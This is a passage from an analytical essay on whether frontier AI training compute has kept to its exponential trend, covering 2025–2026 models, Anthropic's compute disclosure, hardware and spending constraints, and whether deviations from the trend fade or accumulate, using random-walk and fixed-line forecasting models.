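For measuring volatility, however, there is a case for keeping the two largest deviations. Rare, large deviations are part of what such a study measures, and removing these two after the fact is bound to make the trend look more reliable. Nobody forecasting in 2016 could have known to exclude them. A regulator or chip supplier would also have had to deal with the demand for the chips DeepMind used, whether they were playing games or updating a network.

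The exclusion is also hard to apply consistently. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five generated their own games too, but stayed in the data. Developers now train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from the successful ones. Leaving out every system that generates its own training data would exclude many of today's frontier models.

It therefore makes sense to exclude the AlphaGo systems when estimating the growth rate but include them when estimating the scatter. A forecaster of the frontier would then assume growth of about 4.2× a year since 2018 and a typical residual of nearly 0.8 OOM instead of 0.7. The bell curve would still understate the chance of another AlphaGo Zero, because a single typical residual can't describe a series with two extreme values.

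Counting only the compute used for learning, as Epoch AI's current list appears to do, would also change Lyzhov's standstill. GNMT would then be a better starting point for judging GPT-3. Compute doubled every 7.9 months between GNMT and GPT-3, which is less than half as fast as OpenAI's 2018 trend but far from a standstill.

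## Have the frontier models of 2025 and 2026 kept to the trend?

The largest known training runs stayed close to the trend until mid-2025, but several of the most capable models released since then used far less compute than the trend implies. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of its models from that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than an order of magnitude below the trend line.

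### Recent models against the line

Epoch AI's headline growth rate for the training compute of frontier language models is 5× a year. Its mid-2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The table compares recent models with two lines that start from GPT-4 in March 2023, one rising 4× a year and the other 5×.

| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Residual at 4× a year (OOM) | Residual at 5× a year (OOM) |
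|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | about 2.1 × 10²⁶ | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | less than GPT-4.5 | below −0.4 | below −0.7 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | taken as Jul 2026 | less than 10²⁶ | below −1.3 | below −1.6 |

The figure for GPT-4.5 assumes that it used ten times GPT-4's compute. tmychow uses this ratio in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figure is three times Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores, an estimate that looked too low.

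The first four models lie within half an order of magnitude of both lines, which is less than the typical frontier residual of about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The Claude models are much further from the lines than the first four. If the line instead starts from Grok 4 and grows 5× a year, it reaches 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. A model at 10²⁶ FLOP is then 1.4 orders of magnitude below the line, equivalent to two years of trend growth.

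### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI aimed for another tenfold step. No single cluster had enough chips, so the company spread the run over several, as its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in an interview quoted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and ten times as much per output token.

GPT-4.5's extra compute seems to have improved its scores about as much as past experience suggested it would. Using eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, tmychow estimated how scores rise with compute. Meta released these models within eight months of 2024, so most of the difference between them should come from compute rather than better methods. When tmychow extended the relationship between compute and scores from GPT-4, GPT-4.5 scored as well as expected for its compute,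 or slightly better.

But other models had improved more cheaply. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said OpenAI probably found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

OpenAI then used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI concentrated on post-training, which follows pretraining and involves a lot of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably still took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once the company had worked out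 how to scale post-training productively.

A much larger GPT-5 would also have taken many chips away from other work. By You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and 40% utilisation, 200,000 chips would take almost five months. Finishing in three months would have occupied around half of the company's chips. Transformer cites another estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute goes to inference (answering users), which would have left almost nothing for experiments.

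GPT-5 looks like a sharper break from the trend when compared only with earlier GPT models. Their training compute had grown about 100-fold per generation, and keeping that up every two years requires growth of 10× a year. Even if the frontier as a whole had continued to grow at 5× a year, OpenAI would have had to increase compute by less per generation or leave more time between generations.

### Anthropic's disclosure

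On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude. He said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that some had used much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

The same day, Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, also quotes the compute statement from Kaplan's article and adds that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes post-training.

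Anthropic releases small, medium and large versions of Claude, so the small and medium ones alone could make up "most" of the year's releases. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI hardware, points out that the wording allows Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably did as well. At least one model that advanced the frontier must be below the limit, but the disclosure doesn't identify it, and it covers only released models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November, the last of which scored well above anything Anthropic had released.

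Outside estimates for the largest models disagree by enough to put them on or off the trend. A LessWrong estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* gives about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos and for an OpenAI model called Spud. It assumes 200,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation:

4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Anthropic's charts date Mythos Preview to April 2026, when the line from Grok 4 is at 1.7 × 10²⁷. On this estimate, Mythos would be a new record and only 0.1 OOM below the trend. Nesov uses 3 × 10²⁶ as a possible figure for Fable 5, which followed in June. That would be 0.9 OOM below the trend and smaller than Grok 4. The charts show the same pretraining loss, 0.250, for Mythos and Fable 5, so they may well share a base model. If they do, the two estimates can't both be right.

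The estimates disagree partly because the larger one counts operations in FP8, an eight-bit number format, while Nesov's counts them in the 16-bit format BF16. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16, and Nesov says Nvidia's newer Rubin chips do 4.4 times as many. The same chips running for the same time can therefore do 0.3 to 0.6 OOM more FLOP in FP8, purely because each operation is less precise. If developers switch formats at different times, this will add scatter unrelated to the size of their projects.

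Another problem is deciding which compute belongs to which model. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training existing base models and release several versions along the way, and that Anthropic may have trained one Opus model partly on the output of a larger Mythos model. If so, a smaller model can reach the frontier with under 10²⁶ FLOP of its own only because the larger one was trained first. A similar question applies to AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

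McCandlish's claim that outsiders guess too high fits Nesov's experience. He had put the first Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and after the disclosure he considered an estimate of roughly a quarter of that. But Anthropic had a policy reason to publish the figure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as a threshold for regulation, and since June 2026 the company has argued for lowering it to 10²⁵. According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If Anthropic is right, its models' compute is a poor basis for estimating that of other leading models.

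### Leading in compute and leading in capability

The models with the most compute are often not the most capable. Transformer reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. 机器之心 reports scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4.5 scored 137. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 and the older GPT-4o scored 127, though their pretraining losses were about the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Most of the gains in o3 and the Claude models came after pretraining.

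The industry's best score on Epoch AI's original index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Progress in capabilities therefore sped up while several leading models fell below the compute trend.

A frontier defined by compute can easily fail to show a shift to smaller, better models. If five companies each trained one enormous model a year, exactly on the trend, while everyone used smaller and better models from somewhere else, the published growth rate would stay at 5× a year, with almost no scatter. For most Claude models, McCandlish gave only an upper limit on training compute, which isn't enough to place them on the chart.

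If all developers stopped at Grok 4's training compute, the fitted growth rate would also be slow to fall. Suppose the top five models lay evenly along a line of 5× a year from mid-2020 to mid-2025, and all later entries used the same compute as in mid-2025. A straight line fitted at the end of 2026, after eighteen months without growth, would still rise 4.0× a year, just inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6×. If later models were too small to enter the top five, the slope wouldn't change. Because the fit includes only top-five models, a slowdown would mainly reduce the number of recent points rather than add low ones, so the date of the newest model in the fit is worth checking along with the growth rate.

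### Undisclosed runs

The record for training compute may have kept to the trend without anyone outside the companies knowing. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that more training compute was a likely factor in Mythos Preview's jump in capability, although Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. Transformer also mentions claims that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025, but calls them dubious.

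OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen faster recently, which could be a sign of much larger training runs. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted a line with one bend to the losses of OpenAI's released models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Larger training runs can't explain most of the improvement in loss. The loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and by about four times as much, 0.115, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest released model. If GPT-4.5 used five times GPT-4o's compute, and each further fivefold increase lowered the loss by another 0.028, Astra would have needed more than 600 times GPT-4.5's compute, or over 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known data centre would take more than six years to do that. Better data and methods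 must therefore account for most of the improvement, but the losses don't show whether OpenAI also used more compute.

### A shortage of hardware

Hardware was a limit in early 2025, when GPT-4.5 needed several clusters. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, and a trend of 5× a year rises by 1.5 OOM in that time. A company that waited for one new site before its next large run could therefore fall about as far behind the trend as the Claude models of 2026. Chips also improve in steps. Computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending.

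By mid-2026 this explanation no longer works for Anthropic. Epoch AI's summary lists the company's site with Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known data centre, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, the site could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four days, and the 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP that the trend line gives for July 2026 in about three and a half months. Anthropic also needs its chips for other work, but a run of only 10²⁶ FLOP would be small by the company's choice.

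SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has since overtaken New Carlisle and has an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It could complete a training run of about 4.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the trend-line value for December 2026, in roughly three months.

### Compute spent on other things

The strongest explanation for the small runs is that developers got more from spending compute elsewhere. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew about 3× a year. Since a dollar buys 1.49× as much chip performance each year, total compute would have grown about 6× a year at Anthropic and 4.5× at OpenAI. These estimates are rough because the spending also covers older chips and things other than chips. But they suggest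 that the companies' total compute kept up with the training trend even though many of their individual runs didn't.

A single run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in the third quarter. A run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $3.5 billion, more than a third of that spending.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than inference or training runs. Larger models also cost more every time someone uses them, so a company with many customers has a reason to keep its models small. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. But he thinks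 a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

If McCandlish's limit includes post-training, the 10²⁶ FLOP already covers the reinforcement learning for those Claude models, so the missing compute didn't go there. Reinforcement learning can still explain why the total is low, if a little of it improved the models as much as a lot of pretraining would have. That advantage may not last, because late in 2025 Epoch researchers thought post-training compute could keep growing at its then-current rate for little more than a year.

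### A lasting slowdown

Even if companies return to very large runs, growth of 5× a year will be hard to sustain. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. A developer can outgrow the world's supply only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If OpenAI's compute grows 4.5× a year and the world's grows 2.5×, OpenAI's share would rise from 12.5% to half in about two years and four months, an increase its competitors couldn't all match.

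Longer training runs have provided part of the growth, and that will probably end too. Epoch AI found that the training time of 38 frontier language models since 2020 grew 1.4× a year. There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because one that starts earlier has to use older chips and methods. Algorithms improve about 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35×, so a delay of one year makes each dollar of training about 4.05 times as effective. For a fixed release date, the value of a run that lasts L years is proportional to

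L × e^(−rL), where r = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40

This is largest when L = 1/r = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

If training time stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. The frontier would then fall only 0.15 OOM further below the trend each year. That would matter more over a decade, but it can't account for a gap of 1.4 OOM in 2026, even if some developers have already reached the limit on training time.

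Judging by planned data centres, keeping to the trend will probably get harder before then. Meta's Hyperion site is due to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, when the trend line from Grok 4 will be at about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A training run of that size would occupy all of Hyperion for seven months, which is close to the longest run worth doing. Developers could shorten it by using FP8 or by combining several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

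The next runs may be well below that line anyway. In late 2025 You expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The trend rises by only 0.08 OOM in six weeks. Nesov expects the delayed run to start in January 2027 and use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If he is right and the model comes out in July 2027, it will have used three times as much compute as Grok 4 and still be 0.9 OOM below the line.

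## Do deviations fade or accumulate?

There are too few data to tell whether deviations from the trend fade or accumulate. Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2025, the training-compute record rose by an average of 0.69 OOM a year, or almost fivefold, and the yearly rises had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.75 OOM. Deviations seem to accumulate if the series includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and to fade if it leaves them out.

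### Two kinds of noise

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares two models of exponential trends. The paper applies them to the cost of technologies such as solar panels, but the equations work equally well for training compute. Here y is the base-10 logarithm of compute in year t, and b is the average growth in OOM a year.

The first model is a fixed line plus independent noise, which statisticians call trend-stationary:

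yₜ = a + b·t + eₜ

The second is a random walk with drift, in which each year's value starts from the previous year's value:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + b + nₜ

Applying the second equation year after year gives

yₜ = y₀ + b·t + (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₜ)

The fixed line and the random walk differ only in the last term, which is that year's shock, e, for the fixed line and the sum of all the shocks so far for the random walk.

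Suppose compute starts at 10²⁴ FLOP and normally grows by 0.7 OOM a year. The only shock is +1 OOM in year 1, from a single huge project. The table gives the logarithm of compute.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 24.0 | 24.7 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Fixed line | 24.0 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| Random walk | 24.0 | 25.7 | 26.4 | 27.1 |
| Record so far, if the fixed line is right | 24.0 | 25.7 | 25.7 | 26.1 |

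A tenfold shock to compute in year 1 is gone by year 2 if compute varies around a fixed trend line, but it raises compute tenfold permanently if compute follows a random walk. Two forecasters who agree on the growth rate and on compute in year 1 would therefore disagree tenfold about year 3 if one assumed a fixed line and the other a random walk.

With a fixed line, consecutive yearly changes have a correlation of −0.5, because a positive shock raises one year's change and lowers the next year's by the same amount. In a random walk, the correlation is zero.

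Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk because it predicted technology costs more accurately on average, especially over short periods. They couldn't choose between the models by testing each technology separately, because many of their series had only 15 or 20 yearly values and the standard tests for a random walk need far more. They pooled many technologies instead, but frontier training compute is a single series, with 14 year-end values since 2012.

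### One value per year

The hundreds of compute estimates for individual models don't help much in determining whether shocks persist. That requires following a single quantity over time, and the estimates come from unrelated projects. If a university trains a tiny model in March, that is no reason to expect a company's model in April to be smaller.

A test on individual models could be badly misleading. Suppose the general level of compute follows a random walk with a volatility of 0.7 OOM a year. Notable models scatter around that level with a standard deviation of 1.81 OOM, as in Epoch AI's 2024 fit, and about 23 come out each year. Between one release and the next, the general level typically moves by 0.15 OOM, while differences in project size typically separate the two models by 2.6 OOM. The random walk accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in compute differences between successive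 models. An analyst would conclude that deviations vanish by the next release, even though every shock to the general level is permanent.

Each period's models therefore have to be reduced to one value. The average of all notable models is one option, but with 23 models a year its sampling error is about 0.4 OOM, more than half a year's growth. The average of the ten largest models so far is less noisy, but it makes shocks look persistent. A model 3 OOM above the other nine raises the average by 0.3 OOM and continues to raise it until ten larger models have been released.

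The simplest measure is the record, the largest training run so far. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts it by month using Epoch AI's database and warns that recent values may be revised. The record depends on very few estimates, so it is easy to build from published figures, but an error in any of them can distort it.

### The yearly record

The table shows the record training compute at the end of each year. The values up to 2015 are OpenAI's estimates for well-known deep learning systems, and most of the later ones come from Epoch AI. For AlphaGo Zero, the table uses the older estimate, which includes the compute for the games it played against itself.

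| End of | Largest model so far | FLOP | Change (OOM) | Change without AlphaGo Master and Zero (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – | – |
| 2013 | Zeiler and Fergus's image classifier | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 2014 | VGG | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | +1.21 | +1.21 |
| 2015 | Deep Speech 2 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10²¹ | +2.40 | +2.40 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 2.1 × 10²³ | +1.50 | 0 |
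| 2018 | AlphaGo Zero | 2.1 × 10²³ | 0 | +0.12 |
| 2019 | AlphaGo Zero | 2.1 × 10²³ | 0 | +1.10 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| 2021 | FLAN 137B | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| 2022 | Minerva | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | +1.27 | +1.27 |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| | **Mean change** | | 0.69 | 0.69 |
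| | **Standard deviation (K)** | | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| | **Correlation between consecutive changes** | | −0.03 | −0.50 |

In the last column, GNMT keeps the record through 2017. One of Facebook's image classifiers sets a new record in 2018 with 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, and AlphaStar sets another in 2019 with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. This column also applies if AlphaGo Zero's compute is only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the figure on Epoch AI's current list, provided that AlphaGo Master's estimate falls by a similar factor.

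The last three rows are a rough, unpublished calculation from 13 yearly changes. The correlation is almost exactly what a random walk would give if the two AlphaGo systems are included, and almost exactly what a fixed line would give if they are left out. But the standard error is about 0.28, so neither correlation rules out either model.

The annual volatility hardly depends on AlphaGo, because the largest change is GNMT's in 2016. That change is doubtful because OpenAI's partly guessed figure for GNMT could be off by about 0.5 OOM either way, and because the rise may have started earlier. Sevilla and colleagues date the first large-scale model, an early version of AlphaGo, to late 2015. If that model used ten times as much compute as Deep Speech 2, the changes for 2015 and 2016 would be +1.49 and +1.40. K would fall to 0.64 with the later AlphaGo systems and 0.58 without them, and the correlation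 would shrink from −0.50 to −0.20, which would remove most of the evidence for fading.

The start of the series is also debatable, because Google's 2007 language model SB-LM, not AlexNet, held the record at the end of 2012. Starting from SB-LM lowers the mean change to 0.66 and leaves K at about 0.74. Over the five years since 2020, for which the record is better documented, the mean change is 0.64 and K is 0.55.

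The mean is the same in both columns because the changes in between cancel out. Farmer and Lafond point out that in a random walk, the estimated growth rate depends only on the first and last values:

(26.70 − 17.67) / 13 = 0.69 OOM a year

If deviations accumulate, the growth rate is much less certain than a fitted line suggests. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4.9× to 5.7× a year for its frontier fit, which treats the models as independent. If the record instead follows a random walk, 13 changes with a standard deviation of 0.75 give a 90% interval of 2.1× to 12× a year.

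### The plateau after AlphaGo Zero

The main episode in the series is AlphaGo Zero's record in October 2017 and the standstill that followed. In the three years to the end of 2020, the record rose by 0.17 OOM, whereas average growth would have added 2.1. The size of the rise depends on the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's training compute. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would put GPT-3 ahead by 0.35 OOM, but the self-play calculation gives about 3 × 10²³, which would put GPT-3 barely ahead.

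The record for training compute seems to have returned to trend. At the end of 2017, it was 2.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) above a straight line drawn from AlexNet to Grok 4. The gap then shrank to 1.5, 0.8 and finally 0.3 OOM, when GPT-3 held the record. The record has stayed within 0.4 OOM of the line since.

But a random walk would also appear to return to the line. The line is drawn through the last value, so the deviation must be zero in 2025. With a K of 0.75, a random walk would typically be 1.3 OOM from such a line after five of the 13 years, so a deviation of 2.2 OOM is large but not extraordinary. The standstill isn't extraordinary either, because a random walk with this mean and volatility would rise by 0.17 OOM or less in about one in 14 three-year periods.

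The episode also looks like a break in the trend. The record grew 13-fold a year up to AlphaGo Zero and 2.6-fold a year afterwards. On this reading, AlphaGo Zero was the last point of a faster trend rather than a deviation. If the AlphaGo systems are left out and the series is split at GNMT, growth slows similarly, from 11-fold a year to 3.5-fold.

The best evidence that deviations fade is that other developers did not match AlphaGo Zero's compute the following year. The largest new model of 2018 used a twenty-fourth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, and only 1.3 times as much as GNMT had in 2016. If AlphaGo Zero had permanently raised the scale of frontier projects, the models of 2018 should have been at least near its level. This drop is not visible in the record series, which includes only models that used more compute than any before them.

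AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero also kept four other models from setting records for training compute. In the fits by Sevilla and colleagues, seven models set records between 2016 and early 2022, including these two. Excluding the two raises the count to nine, because the four others then become record holders. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to records at all, because outliers tend to dominate them.

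It isn't clear how far this generalises. Developers of translation or image models had no use for the self-play that took most of AlphaGo Zero's compute. A tenfold larger language model might have a more lasting effect, because competitors can copy it and the developer can reuse the data centre. GPT-3 may be an example, since the record for training compute was 0.8 orders of magnitude higher a year and a half later.

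### Forecasting from the latest record

Another way to compare the models is by how well they would have forecast training compute. Epoch AI's 2024 projection from GPT-3, which is a forecast of this kind, comes close to GPT-4 with growth of 4× or 5× a year. It comes nearly as close to Gemini Ultra, giving 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 4× and 8 × 10²⁵ at 5×, against an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

Those growth rates came from data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI acknowledged this problem and also gave the rates a forecaster would have found in 2020, 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. Predictions that start from GPT-3 and use the lower rate are about 0.4 OOM too low for both later models. With the higher rate, they are too high by 0.5 OOM for GPT-4 and 0.7 OOM for Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI considered these predictions reasonably consistent with what happened. That seems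 fair for a forecast over three and a half years, but the result is far weaker than the first.

The calculation also starts from the latest record and adds growth, as a random-walk forecast does. A forecast based on a fixed trend line would have started from the line's value in 2020, regardless of how far GPT-3 was above or below it. The forecast's success therefore gives the random walk some support, but only if starting from the latest record works in general. The table shows forecasts of GPT-4's training compute made the same way from other starting points.

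| Starting model | Starting FLOP | Error at 4× a year (OOM) | Error at 5× a year (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.1 too low | 0.1 too high |
| AlphaGo Zero (older estimate) | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 too high | 1.8 too high |
| AlphaGo Zero (current estimate) | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 too low | 0.7 too low |
| GNMT | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 0.4 too high | 1.0 too high |

Starting from AlphaGo Zero and growing at 4× a year, the forecast gives 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4, about 18 times the estimate of its training compute. GPT-3 was a good starting point partly because the record for training compute had not risen in the more than two years before its release.

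A real forecast from April 2024 was more accurate. Epoch AI wrote that if compute kept growing 4× a year, the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. Growth at that rate from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would have reached 10²⁶ around June. The first known models above that level came out eight months later, in February 2025, but Grok 3 was then only 0.1 OOM above the 4× line.

The comparison is fairer if both models use only the data available at the time and estimate their own growth rates. The table compares them this way on the yearly record series. The fixed-line forecast extends a line fitted to all the values so far, and the random-walk forecast starts from the latest value and adds the average yearly change. The table gives the errors in OOM, and every forecast was too high.

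| Forecast made at the end of | For the end of | Fixed line | Random walk | Fixed line, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | Random walk, without AlphaGo Master and Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2023 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 2023 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2020 | 2025 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The random walk does better than the other model in five of the six comparisons, often by a wide margin. It does worse only when it starts at AlphaGo Zero, where both models do very badly because they would have estimated growth of 13× to 15× a year.

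This is a practical reason to start forecasts from the latest record, but it is weaker evidence that shocks accumulate. The six comparisons share most of their data, and slower growth caused every error. A fixed line fitted to the early years starts too high and rises too steeply. A random-walk forecast also rises too steeply, but it starts from the actual level of compute.

### Errors, breaks and records

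Errors in individual estimates can make a random walk look like fluctuations around a fixed trend line. If an analyst overestimates one record holder's training compute by 0.5 OOM, the estimated increase that year is 0.5 OOM too large and the increase to the next record holder is 0.5 OOM too small, which looks just like a shock that fades.

Epoch AI's confidence labels indicate how large this effect could be. Suppose that shocks never fade, as in a true random walk with a K of 0.7, and that a new model sets the record every year. If every estimate is accurate to within a factor of three, as the "Confident" label implies, consecutive changes have a correlation of about −0.13. The correlation is −0.30 at a factor of ten ("Likely") and −0.39 at a factor of about 30 ("Speculative"), which is most of the way from zero to the correlation a fixed line would give.

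Compute estimates for the largest recent models are often imprecise. Epoch AI says its Grok 4 estimate relies on public statements that are often vague. For Claude Opus 4, it lists 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP but considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ plausible, a range that trend growth would cover in about ten months. Estimates for record-setting models also tend to be too high, which makes the next increase look too small.

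Missing a break in the trend has the opposite effect and makes deviations appear to accumulate, as with the single line fitted across 2010. If frontier growth slowed from 5.3× to 4.2× a year at the start of 2018, compute would be 0.1 OOM below the old line after one year and 0.8 OOM below it after eight, even without any noise. The growing gap would look like a new permanent shock every year.

Allowing for breaks in the trend doesn't solve the problem, because an analyst can always cut a random walk into stretches that look like straight lines with fading noise around them. The more breaks the analyst allows, the more the deviations seem to fade. With only 14 values and only one model like AlphaGo Zero, it is nearly impossible to tell a slowdown around 2018 from a few large permanent shocks.

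The record can't fall, which also distorts the test. In a random walk with a mean change of 0.69 and a K of 0.75, compute would fall in about 18% of years, or two or three years out of 13. The series instead has three years with no change, because the record stays the same however far a year's largest new model falls short of it.

This can bias the result either way. In the three-year example, the fixed line falls by 0.3 OOM in year 2 but the record doesn't, so the shock seems to last longer than it did. The record then rises by only 0.4 OOM in year 3, which looks like a delayed correction. A lasting fall would be even harder to see. To explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI gives an example in which better post-training cuts the cost of reaching a given performance roughly tenfold. If every developer cut its largest run tenfold for that reason, the record would stay flat, just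 as it would if they had all kept training at the old scale.

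## Do the deviations behave like those in hardware series?

In absolute terms, the training-compute record is four to seven times as volatile as the costs of transistors, memory and hard disks. Training compute also grows much faster than those costs fall, and relative to its growth rate it is about as volatile as the cost of DNA sequencing. But faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The rest comes from developers using more chips and running them for longer, and they can change both far more abruptly than engineers can improve a chip.

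### Forecasting 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from computer hardware and solar panels to plastics, beer and milk. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and forecast each cost from every possible past year. For a forecast made in 1990, for example, they averaged the five latest yearly changes and extended that rate from the 1990 cost. They compared the forecasts with actual costs up to 20 years later, which gave 6,391 forecast errors. Some technologies' costs are much more volatile than others, so Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's annual volatility, K, before pooling the errors.

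A random walk with independent shocks predicted mean squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. The errors fit much better if part of each shock carries over into the following year:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = b + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁

Here v is each year's new shock and θ is the fraction of it that carries over to the next year. The best match was θ = 0.63, so a shock that cuts the cost by 0.10 OOM this year cuts it by another 0.063 OOM next year, and both cuts are permanent. Consecutive yearly changes then have a correlation of 0.45.

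The true carry-over may be weaker. The average of the separate θ estimates for each technology is only about 0.25, although Farmer and Lafond rejected that value because it predicts errors that are too small. Many of their yearly figures are also averages over the year, and this averaging alone would give a pure random walk a θ of about 0.27. The estimates for computer hardware are low too, at 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM (the main memory in computers) and −0.15 for hard disks.

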